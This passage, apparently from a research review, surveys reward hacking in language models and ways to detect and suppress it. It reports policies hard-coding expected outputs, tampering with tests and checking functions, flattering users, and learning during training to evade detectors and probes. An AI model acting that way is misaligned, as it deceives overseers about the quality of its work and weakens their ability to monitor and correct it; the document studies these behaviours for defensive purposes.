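The comparison group mattered a lot on ImpossibleBench, although the result without it varied widely between repeats. It made almost no difference on the other two benchmarks, where the exploits formed clusters on the map that were dense enough to stand out within the target group alone.

HDBSCAN did badly on SWE-bench even though it also used the comparison groups. In this test, it clustered the other models' actions, then ranked the target model's actions by how poorly they fit those clusters. This outlier test ranks one-off oddities highly, whereas Hodoscope looks for unusual actions that the target model repeats many times. Zhong and colleagues chose HDBSCAN's main setting using the correct labels, which should have helped it.

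A best-of-N pool has no obvious comparison group, because all candidates come from one policy and one prompt. Developers could compare the highest-scoring candidates with the rest, but excellent answers would be overrepresented among the high scorers, as hacks would be. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a hack that appears in very few runs may not form a visible cluster.

### Separate directions in a reward model

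Reward models also differ in which hacks fool them. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs of responses, each with a good response and a hacked one. The pairs cover 13 types of hack, and most are about law and policy. For the law and policy pairs, GPT-5-mini rewrote a good response to add one flaw while keeping the length and structure similar. The table shows how often three of the reward models preferred the good response.

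| Reward model | Invented sources | Reasoning that suits the user | Disclaimers instead of an answer | Missing caveats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 (0.6B) | 34% | 94% | 83% | 71% |
| InternLM2-reward (1.8B) | 94% | 51% | 64% | 74% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 44% | 74% | 99% | 21% |

A response with invented sources usually fools the first model but almost never the second, which suggests that hacks don't all exploit one general weakness. If they did, the same types should be hard for every model to detect.

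HARVE edits the final linear layer to try to correct these errors. This layer computes the score as w · h, where h is the representation and w is a fixed vector called the reward head.

1. For each reward model, Liu and colleagues select the three or four types of legal hack that fool it most often.
2. For each type, they take the training pairs in which the model prefers the hacked response. They average the differences between the hacked and good representations and rescale the result to length 1. This gives one direction per type.
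3. The directions may overlap, so they use singular value decomposition to find perpendicular directions that span the same space. The matrix P projects any vector onto this space.
4. They replace the reward head with

w_new = w − αPw

where α sets the strength of the edit. At α = 1, the score no longer depends on any of the chosen directions.

On the targeted types, the edited models preferred the good response 21.1 percentage points more often on average. The better of two fine-tuning methods gained much less from the same training pairs.

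Liu and colleagues then asked whether the directions only reflected style. They computed a style direction from the difference between long and short good responses, which they say captures polish and confidence as well as length. It partly overlapped with the hacking directions, with an average cosine of 0.40. On the targeted types, removing only the style direction lowered the rate of correct choices by 0.8 points. Removing only the part of each hacking direction not shared with style raised the rate by 5.3 points, and removing the whole hacking directions raised it by 16.7.

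This is good evidence that the hacks involve more than a single surface cue. Liu and colleagues also infer that hacking comes from several interacting directions, because the whole edit's benefit was larger than the sum of the two partial edits' benefits. But that result could occur without any interaction. Suppose a hacked response leads by 1 point, and removing either part of the direction reduces its lead by 0.6. Either edit alone leaves the hacked response ahead, but both together reduce its lead by 1.2 points, so the other response wins.

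The experiment also doesn't show how many kinds of hack there are, because the method creates one direction for each type the researchers select. The directions come from about nine pairs each on average, and some come from only three. Averages of so few pairs in thousands of dimensions could differ mostly because of noise. A better test would remove one direction averaged over all the types and measure how much of the gain remains.

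The types show some sign of overlap. Accuracy rose for seven of the eight edited models on RM-Bench, a separate test with chat, code, mathematics and safety questions. This suggests that the directions learned from legal hacks also affect other errors, although Liu and colleagues chose the edit's strength partly based on its RM-Bench results.

### What different hacks have in common

The *U-Space* experiment, which found a single direction for hacks in prose, gives stronger evidence of a common element. Its pairs cover 33 ways of cheating. *U-Space* translated the direction into 15 words from the model's vocabulary, then built a new direction from those words alone. On ways of cheating left out of the construction, the new direction had an AUC between 0.91 and 0.97 in three language models. Response length alone gave an AUC of about 0.6.

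The words suggest what the direction measures. They included "bizarre" and "ironically" for Gemma 4, "joke" and "fake" for Magistral, and "grotesque" and "supposedly" for Qwen3.5. The hacks that separated best were strings of jargon, stuffed adjectives and sentences addressed to the judge, unlike the plausible citations and excessive politeness mentioned earlier. *U-Space* therefore describes the direction as a sign of absurdity and pretense. The direction cannot show an intention to cheat, because the models only read responses that the researchers supplied.

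Hacked responses can share a direction and still form several clusters. Suppose there are three kinds of hack, and that genuine responses and each kind of hack have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Each kind is shifted from the genuine responses by 3 in a shared direction and by 5 in a direction of its own. The shared direction separates all the hacks from genuine responses with an AUC of 0.98, but the centers of any two kinds are 7.1 apart, while each is only 5.8 from the center of the genuine responses. A linear classifier trained on one kind would separate that kind from genuine responses almost perfectly, but its AUC on the other kinds would be about 0.86.

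Beigi and colleagues found this kind of partial transfer when they tested their Auditor on hacks it had not been trained to detect. An Auditor trained on either sycophancy or length bias had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77 on the other, not far below its usual performance. When either the training or the test involved code gaming, the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62. They attribute this to code gaming forming a distinct cluster. But honest code also looks very different from honest prose, so the poor transfer may have more to do with that difference than with the type of hack.

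Different hacks can also have a common cause. After Beigi and colleagues trained a policy to game coding tests, its rate of sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training did not reward sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. This suggests that training, unlike best-of-N, can give a policy a general tendency to exploit scoring, even if the resulting responses look nothing alike.

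### Fifty-four types of coding hack

The number of kinds also depends on how finely someone divides them. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, list 54 types of coding hack in ten categories. Their benchmark is called TRACE but is unrelated to the detection method of the same name. The types fall into four broad families:

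| What the hack exploits | Examples |
|---|---|
| The tests | Deleting failing tests, hard-coding expected outputs, writing only the parts of a program that the tests use |
| Measures of code quality | Flooding the code with comments, adding unused code libraries |
| Sources of information | Copying a solution from the web, reading expected values in a debugger |
| The computer running the tests | Storing expected results in a cache, using up resources so that tests don't run |

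The benchmark contains 517 conversations with coding agents, 249 of them honest. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations from instructions that specified which hack to include, and three software engineers checked them. The researchers therefore chose the types of hack in advance rather than finding them as groups in the data.

About 39% of the conversations include more than one type of hack. This complicates clustering whole responses, since a program that both weakens a test and hard-codes an answer belongs in two groups. Hodoscope partly avoids this problem by clustering individual actions.

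TRACE also offers evidence that hacks are easier to recognize when conversations are compared with one another. GPT-5.2 had an F1 score of 45% when it judged each conversation alone. When it judged several together, its score rose to 63%, the highest of the six language models tested. Models were also better at naming the type of hack when a larger share of the group was honest. This fits the ImpossibleBench result, where a reference group of ordinary behavior made the hacks stand out.

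However, the instructions may explain part of the improvement. They were to compare conversations and identify outliers, which makes little sense when there is only one conversation. The conversations in each group also involved different tasks, so comparing candidates for a single prompt might help more.

As in *U-Space*, conspicuous hacks were easier to identify. Models usually named the type correctly when an agent had changed the tests or targeted particular test cases, but they did much worse on style manipulation, leaked information and misuse of tools. Deshpande and colleagues explain that identifying these requires understanding what the user intended.

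### Hacks of degree

An agent either deletes a failing test or doesn't, but padding and flattery are matters of degree, because genuine answers also have some length and often some praise. TRACE, for example, defines comment flooding as having more lines of comments than of code. A program with 50 lines of code therefore counts as hacked with 51 lines of comments but not with 49, though the two versions barely differ.

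For hacks like these, it may make more sense to ask how much of the score is unearned. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 points for every 50 unnecessary words. An answer with 50 such words gets 0.1 unearned points, and an answer with 500 gets 1.

Whether the hacked response is the longer or the shorter one may depend on the reward model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had reward models choose between a wrong answer to a math problem and a correct one, which was either concise or verbose. An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was verbose. Several newer models chose it less often when it was verbose, probably because their training data had been selected to discourage verbosity. Padding therefore exploits the older model, while a short, wrong answer may exploit the newer ones.

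Fein and colleagues reduced the reward model's length bias and its bias against expressing uncertainty by removing a single direction for each from the model's representation. A direction can represent a smooth range from short to long, so this does not imply a boundary. The same method did not work for sycophancy, which is further evidence that hacks of degree are not all alike.

These biases are also connected. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on trivia questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed about the same. The policy had apparently found another way to get high scores from the reward model. If padding and overconfidence can replace each other, many responses probably contain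 some of both, which makes separate "padded" and "overconfident" clusters less likely.

People's judgements also suggest that flattery is a mixture. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) identifies uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement as distinct factors in how people rate chatbots, though all three share an overall construct. People tended to see obsequiousness as negative and excitement as positive, so a filter for flattery in general would also remove some warmth that users like.

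The best argument for a boundary comes from cases where flattery conflicts with a fact. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied language models that agreed with users about arithmetic and simple facts, using only questions the models could answer correctly when asked neutrally. In the early layers of one model, the activation directions for agreeing with a false claim and agreeing with a true one were almost the same (cosine 0.99). By layer 25 they were nearly perpendicular (0.07), and in the middle layers the two kinds of agreement could be separated with an AUC above 0.97. Praise had its own direction throughout. Adding or subtracting any one of the three directions mainly changed the matching behavior.

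So the policy can represent two answers in clearly different ways even when both agree with the user. But the claims in this experiment were sums, which are either right or wrong, so the model could be representing whether the user's claim is true, without a separate representation of flattery. Vennemeyer and colleagues also did not distinguish sincere praise from excessive praise, where a boundary would be hardest to draw.

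*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found less separation. Its direction for sycophancy captured agreement in general, so using it to suppress sycophancy also reduced agreement with some true statements. The effect's strength varied continuously with a simple measure of the model's behavior, which fits with sycophancy being a matter of degree.

A hack of degree could still fall in a separate group if the policy rarely produces anything in between. But that group could also contain many genuine responses, as in the earlier example of headed and plain answers.

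## What can a detector built on this structure do?

A detector can be useful even if hacked responses don't form a cluster. How useful depends largely on how common hacks are and on whether the policy trains against the detector. A detector that is good enough to flag answers for human review may stop working when its score becomes part of the training reward.

### Rare hacks and false alarms

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small network to turn records of AI agents' command-line work into vectors, then fitted a linear classifier to flag the hacked runs. The AUC was 0.95. At a cut-off that flagged 5% of honest runs, the classifier caught 83% of hacked ones. If π is the base rate, the share of flags that are correct (the precision) is

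0.83π / [0.83π + 0.05(1 − π)]

| Base rate | Hacks caught per 10,000 responses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 2% |
| 2% | 166 | 490 | 25% |
| 10% | 830 | 450 | 65% |
| 30% | 2,490 | 350 | 88% |

About a third of the test runs were hacked, so most of the detector's flags were correct. In an ordinary pool where 2% of candidates are hacks, only one flag in four would be correct.

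When hacks are rare, reducing false alarms improves precision much more than catching more hacks. At a base rate of 2%, catching every hack would raise precision only from 25% to 29%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 63%. Jiang and colleagues' combined detector caught 99% of shortcuts at a 1% false-alarm rate. But at the 0.9% base rate they measured under a neutral prompt, about half of its flags would be wrong.

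### What the detector relies on

Belenky and colleagues' classifier relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. Without that text, its AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.62, and it caught only 9% of hacks at the same false-alarm rate. A network trained from the start without the reasoning reached an AUC of 0.76 but caught only 23%. It tended to catch agents that searched for the program checking their work and to miss those that explored files in ways that looked routine.

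Large language models that saw only the actions had an average AUC of 0.92, so the actions contain more evidence than these networks used. A detector that depends on the reasoning is easier to fool. When a language model rewrote the reasoning in 30 detected hacks in neutral terms and left the commands unchanged, seven of the hacks were no longer detected.

The data may also exaggerate how much the reasoning reveals. The dataset's creators had prompted agents to hack, then used a language model to rewrite the hacked runs without references to hacking. They did not rewrite the honest runs, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognize the rewriter's style.

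Belenky and colleagues also ran HDBSCAN on the vectors to look for different kinds of hack. The clusters barely matched the hack labels, with an adjusted mutual information of 0.054 (0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). Training had broken down in that experiment, so this is only weak evidence against natural clusters.

### Results across sources and kinds of hack

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined parts of eleven public datasets into one benchmark. They tested six general-purpose language models as detectors on 5,021 responses and agent transcripts from six of the sources. The AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.96, and the false-alarm rates from 2% to 35%. If 2% of responses were hacks, a detector that caught every hack but had a 35% false-alarm rate would be right in only about 5% of its flags.

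The table shows the accuracy of the four strongest models that Quan and colleagues tested on all six sources.

| Kind of hack | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward tampering | Replacing the checking function with one that always passes | 98–100% |
| Style gaming | Adding superlatives to a letter scored on positive words | 91–95% |
| Deception | Reading the answer from a file, then inventing plausible guesses | 90–92% |
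| Evaluation gaming | Hard-coding the expected outputs | 79–92% |
| Environment exploitation | Changing a timeout so that a failing test passes | 54–72% |

The last row comes from at most 43 examples. The same four models were also 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the two sources with long transcripts of agents using tools. Those sources differ from the others in several ways, including the mix of hacks, so length may not be the cause.

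Training a detector did not reliably help with unfamiliar sources. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on five sources and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each source. The average AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.90, but on one source it fell from 0.87 to 0.73. A detector trained on free-form responses had an AUC of 0.997 on new free-form responses but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions, slightly worse than guessing. This result fits the evidence that there are many kinds of hack, although the change of format could also explain it.

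### What a flawed verifier can and cannot teach

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with an automatic checker, or verifier, that accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones. It proves that one cannot tell from the training record alone which accepted responses are wrong, or whether any are, even if the record includes every response, score and gradient.

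Suppose the verifier accepts two responses, A and B, one of which is correct and the other a hack. The verifier gives the same feedback whichever one is the hack, so training produces the same record in both cases. A monitor that uses only this record must classify the responses the same way in both cases, and will be wrong in one of them. Similarly, any adjustment that makes B less likely helps if B is the hack and does harm if B is correct.

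The same reasoning applies to clusters. An algorithm might find that accepted responses form two tight groups, but the groups would look the same if their labels were swapped, so identifying the hacked group requires outside information. This could be the 32 labeled examples in GRIFT or the knowledge that an agent shouldn't edit its tests. The theorem rules out guarantees based on the record alone, but a detector with such information can still work well.

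The verifier's feedback does teach the policy to produce accepted responses. Moya and colleagues show that the hacked share of those responses, q, grows when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Here s_H, s_G and s_N are the gradients that make hacked, correct and rejected responses more likely. The second term always favors hacks. It is larger when hacks are common and when their average gradient is far from that of correct responses. So a larger distance between these average gradients makes hacks easier to detect, but it can also make them more common during training.

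In the simplest case, a policy chooses among three fixed responses, one of each kind, and has a separate parameter for each. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so the hacked share grows only if it is already above one half. In a language model, responses share parameters, so hacks can come to dominate even if they start below one half. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, correctness improved throughout when hacks started at 10% of accepted responses, but rose and then fell when they started at 30%.

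Moya and colleagues use "selective control" to mean making hacks less likely without making correct responses less likely. This requires auditing some of the accepted responses to find out whether they are really correct. Their method finds the parameter change that would make the audited hacks less likely, then removes the part that would affect the overall acceptance rate. Because the verifier accepts every correct response and the acceptance rate stays the same, any probability that hacks lose goes to correct responses.

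A test of this correction used a small language model that had to replace digits according to rules, and a verifier that checked only the last two. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% of all responses were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct, and auditing only a quarter of accepted responses still gave 95.2%. Partial auditing probably worked well because the task had one main hack, copying a misleading hint from the prompt. If a task had many kinds of hack, audits of one kind might reveal little about the others.

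### Ways to use a detector

| Use | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed hack | Pressure to evade the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing a sample | Reviewers' time | A kind of hack may go unnoticed | None |
| Dropping candidates before selection | One of many good answers | The hack may win | One round of selection |
| Filtering training data | One good example | The policy may learn the hack | One round of selection |
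| Penalizing during training | Honest work becomes less likely | The hack becomes more likely | Many rounds |
| Stopping training early | Some useful training | Training continues too long | Little |

*EvilGenie* audits solutions using held-out tests, checks for edited test files and language-model judges. A person reviews any flagged case. The researchers also checked some unflagged solutions, which matters because reviewing only flagged cases cannot reveal what the detectors miss.

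In best-of-N sampling, auditing the winners is much more efficient than auditing the whole pool. In the earlier example, a hack made up 0.1% of responses and outscored everything else. A reviewer would have to read about 3,000 random candidates for a 95% chance of seeing one. At N = 512, the hack wins 40% of selections, so reading six winners gives the same chance.

**Dropping candidates.** Filtering candidates before selection can work even when the detector has low precision. Suppose we filter the pools in the same example with a detector that is as accurate as the one from Belenky and colleagues and makes errors unrelated to the reward score. Only 2% of its flags would be correct, and it would wrongly remove about 26 of 512 candidates, but the candidates left would include answers almost as good as those removed. The chance that a hack is selected would fall from 40% to 8%, and the average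 true reward would rise from 0.60 to 0.91.

The filter makes hacks about six times rarer, so it delays the decline in quality instead of preventing it. At N = 2,048, a hack would still win 29% of the time, so limiting N remains useful. The filter would do more harm if its false alarms fell mainly on the best answers, which may look unusual too.

**Filtering training data.** Khalifa and colleagues removed all hacked examples from the initial fine-tuning data. Hacking stayed near zero throughout later reinforcement learning, even though the loophole was still open. They knew exactly which examples were hacked, but GRIFT's results suggest that a less accurate filter can also help.

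**Stopping a run early** requires a measure that tracks average quality, such as the share of outliers that Miao and colleagues used. Training loss is a poor choice. In *EvalStop* (2026), a rule that stopped runs when the loss leveled off was right only about half the time, because the loss followed a similar course in healthy and hacking runs. A rule based on separate evaluations was right 98% of the time. Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computation, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%.

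*SimHack* (2026) tries to predict before training begins when hacking will start. It uses a simulator based on 325 training runs to choose prompts and their order, and these choices delayed the start of hacking by 96.6% in later real runs. It also found that moving from easy to hard problems made hacking worse.

### Why training selects for hacks that the detector misses

Suppose 90% of hacks are crude and a detector catches 95% of them. The other 10% are subtle, and it catches only 10% of those. The detector then catches about 87% of all hacks, but two-thirds of the hacks it misses are subtle.

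If the policy learns from the responses that pass, and its next hacks have the same mix as those that escaped, the detector will catch only 38% of them. After another round, it will catch 12%. The same detector catches fewer hacks because training reinforces the ones it misses, even if the policy has no information about the detector.

This happens because the detector misses one kind of hack more often than the other. If it caught every hack with the same 87% probability, the mix of the two kinds would stay the same, and so would the detection rate. For training, whether a detector's errors follow a pattern therefore matters as well as how many it makes.

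Jiang and colleagues penalized responses during training using a detector based on word frequencies, and the detector's AUC on the policy's passing programs fell from 0.96 to 0.14. The policy had largely stopped writing comments in its shortcuts, and 339 of 344 shortcuts scored below 0.5. A detector based on activations, which they had not used in training, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts. This is a good reason to keep a different kind of detector out of training and use it only as a check.

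But a second detector may have the same weaknesses. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a policy against one language-model judge in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. The judge's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points in three runs. Three other judges not used in training lost 30 to 34 points on the same responses. The policy had learned to put reassuring explanations after its code, and the share of hacks with such explanations rose from 5% to 29%.

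### When penalties work

Wong and colleagues' experiments build on *Steering RL Training*, their 2025 benchmark of interventions. In both, Qwen3-4B solves programming problems but can also redefine the function that runs the tests. The model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses before training, and hacked in 79% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

The benchmark compared penalizing flagged responses with screening, which leaves them out of the training update. With perfect labels, penalties kept hacking near 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Penalties based on a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's activations, also prevented hacking in all three runs. But when Wong and colleagues later repeated the comparison with ten runs per method and a probe trained on other kinds of data, the policy still learned to hack in most of the runs with penalties.

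A simple calculation helps explain the difference. Let R be the reward for passing the tests, P the penalty for a flagged response, and s the share of honest attempts that succeed. If the detector flags a share r of hacks and f of honest attempts, honest work has the higher average reward only when

P(r − f) > R(1 − s)

In these experiments, the penalty equaled the reward and about 35% of honest attempts succeeded, so r − f had to exceed 0.65 for hacking to earn less on average than an honest attempt. In a test before training, the later probe caught 51% of hacks and flagged about 10% of other responses, a difference of 0.41. Hacking would therefore have earned more on average even if the policy had never learned to evade the probe. A probe trained on hacks from the same programming task had a difference of about 0.87, and it suppressed hacking.

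The policy also learned to evade the weaker probe. At first, its hacks exploited errors the probe already made. Later, its activations changed so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors with random errors. Those with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real detectors that were equally or more accurate before training, which supports the argument about patterned errors.

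The formula also fits Jiang and colleagues' results. Their reward for passing was 1, and about 30% of attempts were honest passes when the penalty worked, so P(r − f) had to exceed about 0.7. A maximum penalty of 0.5 could not reach that threshold, and 81% of passing programs were shortcuts. Shortcuts fell from 82–91% of passing programs without a penalty to 1–5% with a penalty of 10, while honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–31%. The result held in runs of up to 360 steps and in a shorter test with a larger model.

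So training with a detector can work, at least for a while. Ustaomeroglu and Qu had similar success when they reduced the reward for flagged text. But large penalties are risky. In Wong and colleagues' strongest setting, 40% of runs ended up producing almost only wrong answers.

Another option is to make honest work more rewarding, since the detector doesn't have to be as good when s is higher. When Wong and colleagues used easier problems, 60% of runs without a detector learned to hack, compared with 100% on the hard set. They recommend using easier problems or increasing difficulty gradually, but *SimHack*'s finding about easy-to-hard ordering is a reason to be cautious about the gradual increase.

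In their other two tasks, a response could hack to a greater or lesser degree. In one, a medical chatbot could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the other, a model could earn more reward by filling a biography with invented details. Simple penalties worked poorly. With a lower cut-off, easier problems and a better judge, sycophantic answers fell by 23 percentage points and hacked biographies by 86. A probe reduced hacked biographies by only 9 points. It had caught 68% of the hacks in its own dataset but only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

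### Correcting the policy as it writes

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, avoid training against the detector. They studied Qwen3.5-27B as a coding agent, with transcripts of up to 120 turns. From 24 transcripts, they computed the direction, v, that separates sentences in which the model plans a hack from sentences in which it declines one. During generation, they limit how far each activation, h, can go in that direction:

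new h = h − max(0, v · h − τ) v

Activations below the threshold τ stay the same. Those above it move back just far enough to reach it.

On programming tasks with deliberately wrong tests, the model hacked 27% of the time without intervention. Capping reduced this to 3% or less without a significant loss of ability on ordinary problems, and adding a direction found by optimization reduced it to 0%. The methods also reduced hacking in written tasks, after the researchers adjusted the thresholds on 91 examples.

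A written list of principles in the prompt did almost as well, with a 2% hack rate. Meek and colleagues expect prompts to become less reliable over long tasks, which is plausible, but their main comparison doesn't show it. The policy also wasn't trained with the cap in place, so it couldn't adapt to it. Training it that way could bring back the usual selection pressure.

### Matching safeguards to structures

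If hacked responses form one separate cluster, a few labels are enough to identify it. If a reviewer reads 20 random members and all are hacks, at least 86% of the cluster is probably hacked (95% confidence). A filter can then remove the group with few errors. If the cluster comes from a single loophole, closing that loophole is better. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes both approaches for a coding model. The developers deleted project history that could reveal solutions, tested each submission in a separate environment, and gave zero reward to passing submissions that a judge classified as hacks.

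If reward hacks form several small clusters, developers need more labels and more varied detectors. Jiang and colleagues tested their detector on kinds of shortcut left out of its training. Its AUC was 0.99 for shortcuts in the solution file but only 0.76 to 0.82 for test tampering. Developers could train a separate detector for each known kind, but the false alarms would add up. Ten detectors that each flag a different 1% of honest responses would together flag 10%. Developers would also need to audit a random sample of the winning responses to find kinds that nobody has labeled.

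If hacks lie on a continuum, a strict cut-off works badly, especially in training. If a reward model adds 0.1 points for every 50 unnecessary words, as in the earlier example, and a filter rejects answers with more than 250 of those words, the policy can still gain almost 0.5 points by stopping just below the limit. Subtracting the unearned points instead would remove the incentive, if the detector could count the unnecessary words accurately. Soft best-of-N and activation capping also avoid dividing responses into two groups. But removing one bias can make another more important, as Lamparth and colleagues found with their length penalty.
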